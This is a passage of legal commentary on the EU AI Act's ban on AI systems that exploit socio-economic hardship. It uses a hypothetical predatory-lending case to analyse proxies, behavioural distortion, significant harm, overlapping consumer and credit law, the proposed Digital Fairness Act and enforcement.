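The words "due to" remove much of the disagreement. Suppose a trading app notices that the surgeon bets recklessly after a loss and sends him risky offers at those moments. Point (b) does not apply, even if he belongs to a protected group, because his ethnicity has nothing to do with his susceptibility. Suppose instead that an investment app infers that a wealthy woman belongs to a small religious community, and tells her falsely that its fund is the only one her faith permits. That app exploits a susceptibility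 that comes from her membership. A court could apply the ban in her case but not in his without measuring either person's income. This is probably the best reading, because it follows the recital's wording and still requires a real connection between belonging to the minority and the exploitation.

### Which data count as a proxy for hardship?

Companies rarely record that a customer is poor, but a model can infer it from the postcodes, purchase histories and device details they hold. Article 5 does not mention such proxies, so the European Commission's guidelines are the main official source on them.

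The Commission includes low-income postcodes in its example of predatory financial advertising. More generally, it treats targeting characteristics that "closely correlate" with protected ones much like deliberately targeting the protected ones. A system that disadvantages poor people only because of accidental bias in its training data does not automatically breach the ban. The Commission adds that proxies can also be linked to race, ethnicity, nationality or religion. A postcode may reveal ethnic origin as well as income, so a company that deletes income from its data may still be targeting a protected group.

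The Commission lists several permitted factors, namely the brand and model of a person's phone, the size of their city, and how much and where they travel. These may reflect someone's general economic position, but they are not "determinative" of a specific one.

These examples are hard to reduce to one rule. A postcode does not determine anyone's situation either, because well-off people live in poor districts. The people targeted in the Commission's example live in low-income postcodes and are also in a dire financial situation, so it is unclear whether the postcode alone would be enough. The exclusion is also badly worded, because it applies to variables that "do not tangentially correlate" with vulnerable groups. Taken literally, this would exclude very little, since the price of a phone correlates at least tangentially with income. The Commission presumably meant variables that correlate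 only tangentially.

A larger difficulty is that models can combine several poor proxies into a better one. Suppose 5% of a lender's customers are over-indebted, and old phones are twice as common among them as among other customers. About 9.5% of customers with old phones are then over-indebted, so an old phone alone is a poor proxy. Now suppose the model finds five such signals, independent of one another within each group. The odds that a customer is over-indebted start at 1 to 19 and double with each signal, reaching 32 to 19, so about 63% of customers with all five signals are over-indebted. Real signals overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but a model can also use hundreds of them.

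A company could argue that each of its variables is permitted and that the exclusion therefore protects the whole system. It could also reasonably argue on policy grounds that if any combination of data could serve as a proxy for poverty, ordinary advertisers would never know whether they were complying with the ban. Nearly all marketing data correlate with income, and recital 29 says that common and legitimate practices such as advertising are not harmful in themselves.

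The better view is that phone models and travel habits count when a system combines them into an accurate estimate of hardship. The Commission excluded them because they reveal little about hardship, and that reason doesn't apply to an accurate estimate. Ordinary advertisers would be little affected, because reaching indebted people is prohibited only if the system also meets the ban's other conditions. An authority would have to examine whom the system selects as well as which variables it uses. It would need to know which customers were in debt, and a lender that relied on phones and travel habits may never have recorded that.

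## When does using someone's hardship become prohibited exploitation?

A company can look for people in hardship without breaking the ban, as debt advisers do. The ban applies when an AI system exploits the hardship, materially distorts someone's behaviour, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

In a hypothetical example, Marta, a warehouse worker, takes home €1,400 a month and has €110 left after rent, food and other fixed costs. She is deep enough in debt to belong to a protected group. An online lender's AI system predicts when people's accounts are about to run out of money and shows them a loan advertisement that day. The advertisement offers "breathing space" beside a countdown clock. Marta borrows €600 and must repay €960 in six monthly instalments of €160. Each instalment exceeds her spare money by €50, so over six months she will be €300 short. Her credit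 union would have lent her the same sum for a total repayment of €630, in six monthly instalments of €105 that she could just afford.

### Must the system use information about the hardship?

The Act does not define "exploits". Galli and Novelli ask whether the system must have and use information about a person's vulnerability, or whether it is enough that vulnerable people come to harm. They contrast two systems that harm poor people, only the first of which uses their poverty. The first identifies a user who is struggling financially and bombards him with advertisements for high-interest payday loans. The second recommends healthcare without considering what users can afford, so some poorer users go into debt for expensive treatments and others go without care.

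Galli and Novelli do not settle whether exploitation requires some use of the vulnerability, but the wording of the Act suggests that it does. The phrase "the objective, or the effect" applies to the distortion of behaviour, so a harmful effect does not remove the need to show exploitation. The Act also uses different language for side effects, which would be unnecessary if every such harm were exploitation. Under Article 9(9), providers of high-risk systems must consider whether their product is likely to have an "adverse impact" on vulnerable groups. Galli and Novelli give the example of a hiring system that marks down disabled applicants for career gaps caused by medical treatment.

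The European Commission largely agrees. It defines exploitation as "objectively making use" of vulnerabilities in a harmful way, and it does not count an app as exploitative merely because disabled people cannot use it. Accidental bias is not automatically exploitation either. But a company exploits people if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against those in a specific socio-economic situation and that significant harm is reasonably likely, and fails to correct the problem. The healthcare recommender could therefore become exploitative without any change to its software, once the company learned from complaints what was happening.

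That extension depends on unlawful discrimination, but the EU's equality directives cover grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, not poverty. The recommender's owner could argue that treating poor patients badly is not unlawful discrimination unless most of them also share a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. Read strictly, the extension would cover few cases that concern poverty alone.

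The word "objectively" helps with a harder version of the loan case. A model with no data labelled "debt" could still learn that people who check their balance several times a night are the most likely to accept a loan. Even if nobody at the company knows why this works, the system is using hardship, because signs of hardship determine whom it targets and when.

A practical test is whether the system would have treated Marta differently if her finances had been sound. The lender's system would have, but the healthcare recommender would not. A supermarket that sends discount vouchers to poorer customers would also meet this test, so the other conditions are needed to distinguish harmful from helpful targeting.

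### When does an advertisement distort a choice?

The ban on manipulative techniques in point (a) requires that a person's ability to make an informed decision be appreciably impaired. Point (b) does not. The European Commission explains that the vulnerabilities covered by point (b) already reduce people's capacity to make such decisions. Marta read the price and accepted it because her rent was due. The lender could argue under point (a) that she made an informed decision, but that argument would not be enough by itself under point (b).

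The Commission's explanation is not entirely consistent. The Commission wants authorities to interpret material distortion the same way under points (a) and (b), but its definition for point (a) includes an appreciably impaired ability to decide. Applying the whole definition to point (b) would bring back a requirement that legislators left out. It is better to apply only the rest of the definition, which requires the influence to be substantial and to change what people do.

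The lender's own experiments could show whether that happened. Imagine that it tested three versions of its campaign, each on 10,000 people in arrears:

| Advertisement | Loans taken |
|---|---|
| Plain wording, random day | 200 |
| Plain wording, day when the account is nearly empty | 450 |
| "Breathing space" and countdown clock, day when the account is nearly empty | 700 |

Better timing more than doubled the number of loans, but this does not prove distortion. People with empty accounts need money more, and a lender can reasonably say that it reached them when a loan was useful. The 250 extra loans in the last group are harder to defend, because those people had no greater need for money than the people in the second group, so the extra loans came from the clock and the wording.

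An authority could not tell whether Marta was one of the 250, but it probably would not have to, because the European Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, under which a practice need only be likely to change a consumer's decision. Authorities would normally consider an average member of the targeted group, or a specific individual if the system closely tailors its messages. Accurate information is not a complete defence, since the Court of Justice has held under the directive that it can mislead through its presentation.

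In an extreme case, the timing of a loan offer could be enough to make it prohibited exploitation. If the system timed the offer for the night before an eviction, when the credit union was closed, an authority might show that many borrowers would have taken a cheaper loan the next morning. If the countdown clock worked equally well on people without financial problems, the Commission would apply point (a) instead, because the technique would not depend on hardship.

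### How much harm is significant?

The Act does not define significant harm, so the European Commission lists factors for authorities to weigh: severity, context and cumulative effects, scale and intensity, the victims' vulnerability, and how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible. It borrows these by analogy from other areas of EU law. The two judgments it cites are about nature conservation, one on cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea and the other on a road scheme near Galway that threatened limestone pavement. Neither is much help to a court assessing household debt, but the factors are sensible.

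Marta's loan costs her €360, about a quarter of a month's income. A manager with €1,500 to spare each month would hardly notice the same loss. Marta's monthly shortfall also means she must miss another bill, cut back on essentials or borrow again. The Commission counts financial exclusion and economic instability as harm, as well as the money lost. It warns that a risk acceptable for most adults may be unacceptable for disadvantaged people.

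Scale matters too, but the harm to each person must still be serious. The Commission says the individual effects must be "material and significant in each case". A lender that used hardship to overcharge a million people by €5 each would probably not breach point (b), even though it would gain €5 million.

The harm need not have happened yet. An authority could act on the day Marta signed if the lender's records showed that most borrowers in her position defaulted or refinanced. The authority would also ask whether the lender could have foreseen this and what steps the lender took to prevent it. If Marta could afford the loan and defaulted only because her employer later closed, the harm would come from an outside event that the lender could not reasonably have foreseen.

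The Commission recommends that authorities take a precautionary approach where significant harm is possible but uncertain. It also wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. Authorities could do both by reading the legal terms narrowly and taking precautions when the facts are uncertain. A court may still hesitate to uphold a fine for harm that remains doubtful. Precaution is easier to justify when an authority orders a company to change or withdraw a system.

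Small changes to Marta's case could produce a different result:

| Changed fact | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees the same advertisement on the same day | No exploitation of her hardship |
| Plain wording on the same day produces almost as many loans | Weak evidence of distortion, unless the timing itself is abusive |
| The loan costs €15 and she can afford the instalments | No significant harm, unless the system repeatedly draws her back |
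| The lender checks what applicants can afford and refuses unaffordable loans | Harm is much less likely |
| The lender never intended to harm anyone | No difference to whether it breached the ban |

### Insurance and lawful lending

The European Commission gives insurance pricing as an example of possible harm. AI-based pricing that exploits people's socio-economic situation may make poorer customers pay more for the same cover, which leaves them less able to meet an unexpected expense.

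Charging a poorer customer more is not always exploitation. Suppose one tenant pays €300 a year for home insurance and a poorer tenant pays €390. If burglaries are much more common in the poorer tenant's district, the extra €90 may reflect the cost of insuring her. But if the expected claims are identical and the insurer charges her more because its model predicts that she won't shop around, the insurer is much closer to exploiting her situation.

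Even then, the authority must show material distortion. A high price is not a distortion in itself, and a customer who sees the price and pays it may be behaving as she would have anyway. The case would be stronger if the insurer also used its model to discourage her from comparing offers, for example by sending the renewal notice when she was least likely to read it. The Commission uses its example of unequal insurance prices to illustrate harm and does not apply the other conditions to it, so the example does not establish that such pricing meets them.

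At the other extreme, the Commission accepts that a bank may use a client's age or socio-economic situation as an input for loans and mortgages. Such a system does not exploit vulnerabilities if it complies with EU law on financial services, consumer protection, data protection and non-discrimination, is designed to protect and support vulnerable people, and benefits them. Marta's lender predicts that her account is about to run empty. A bank could use the same prediction to move a payment date or offer a cheap overdraft.

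Most commercial lending lies in between. A licensed lender may obey every rule and describe its loans accurately, but design its system to make a profit rather than to support people in debt. The Commission's exception does not clearly cover that lender. In the Commission's view, legal compliance makes a breach of the ban less likely but does not rule one out. Whether the lender breached the ban would depend mainly on how far the targeting changed borrowers' choices and what happened to those borrowers afterwards.

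If a lender's advertising system narrowly avoids the ban, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not normally apply to it either. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that price life and health insurance, but not those that target loan advertisements.

### What do other laws already cover?

An authority may be able to take action against Marta's lender without the AI Act, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also applies to her advertisement. The European Commission points out that consumer law has no threshold of significant harm. The lender that overcharges a million people by €5 each could therefore breach the directive, even though point (b) would probably not apply. The AI Act covers more people than the directive, including workers and benefit claimants, and more kinds of harm.

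Credit law concerns the loan itself. Under the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, lenders must assess whether borrowers can repay, and member states must have measures against excessive charges. Marta cannot afford €160 a month, so the lender may have broken the law by granting the loan, regardless of the advertisement. In a country with a strict cap on the cost of credit, the price alone could be illegal. Credit law is less helpful against an advertisement that steers someone into an affordable but poor-value loan.

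Equality law would apply if the system directed expensive loans mainly to members of an ethnic minority, and the claimant would not have to prove significant harm. But socio-economic situation is relevant to EU equality law mainly where it overlaps with a protected characteristic, so the law might not apply to a system that treated all poor people equally badly.

One practice can breach several of these laws at once, which the Commission considers useful because the laws protect different interests. The Commission also cites the sector rules on insurance. It notes that EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, has issued a statement on unfair price differences that could also fall under the AI Act when insurers use AI. For small losses, then, the other laws provide most of the protection. Point (b) adds most when the harm is serious and the victim is not a consumer, or when an authority wants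 to stop a provider from selling the system at all.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the EU published the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, a proposal to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that an earlier consultation asked whether the law should stop companies from targeting consumers' temporary or permanent vulnerabilities, including financial ones.

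The proposal only partly does so. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, Article 5(3) would broaden the directive's list of vulnerabilities to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Two of the proposal's other articles are directly relevant here:

- Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if it uses specially protected data, such as data on health or religion.
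- Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances, not only from categories such as age and disability. The proposal is broader than the AI Act in this respect, because a bereaved consumer could qualify. It is narrower in Marta's case, because her debt would have to impair her judgement, and she fully understood the price. Point (b) of the AI Act does not require impaired judgement.

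Article 12 would not help her much either. Financial distress is not among the specially protected kinds of data, so a lender could still use it to target adults. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 does not include it. She would have to rely on the proposal's general rules against unfair practices and manipulative interfaces, which might cover the countdown clock.

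Article 13 would help the insured tenant more, because it refers to harm without requiring it to be significant. But her insurer would have to know with reasonable certainty that she was vulnerable, and neither article would oblige companies to process extra personal data to find out. An insurer whose model charged poor customers more without labelling them as poor could argue that it didn't know they were vulnerable. That defence is weaker under the AI Act, because a system's effect can be enough for the ban to apply.

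In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises the proposal for leaving people with too much responsibility for protecting themselves. She is a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights and argues that online vulnerability depends on a person's situation, since financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Her argument fits Marta's case well, because the same advertisement might have had little effect a week after payday.

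The Parliament and the Council had not taken positions when the proposal appeared, and either may restore the wider advertising ban. Under the current draft, the new rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The Commission could itself investigate certain widespread infringements and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

### Who enforces point (b), and what must they prove?

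The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the ban against the EU's own institutions, and national market surveillance authorities enforce it against everyone else. A national authority can open a case without a complaint. If the case affects other countries, the authority must inform the European Commission and its counterparts there. Under the Act's safeguard procedure, the Commission can then decide whether the system is a prohibited practice, so that a lender's system is not banned in one country and allowed in another.

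This enforcement system has applied only since August 2026. When the Commission reviewed the prohibitions in spring 2026, member states still lacked concrete cases. Marta's case gives an idea of the evidence an authority would need.

To prove exploitation, the authority would compare the people the system selected with independent records of debt and examine which signals influenced the selection. The model's training objective and internal company messages could show what the lender was trying to achieve. The best evidence of distortion would be experiments like the three-part test above. If the lender had never run one, the authority could compare borrowing before and after the system's introduction, although a rise in rents or energy prices might explain part of any increase. Repayment records, later loans and complaints would provide proof of harm, and could also show when the lender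 first learned of the problem.

Several companies may hold this evidence. The lender knows who defaulted, an advertising platform may know who saw the offer and when, and a software supplier may be the only one able to explain the model. The Commission accepts that a system's opacity may affect whether an authority can establish causation, but it does not say who should get the benefit of the doubt. If the company does, a lender that keeps few records and runs no experiments will be harder to fine than one that tests its advertisements carefully.
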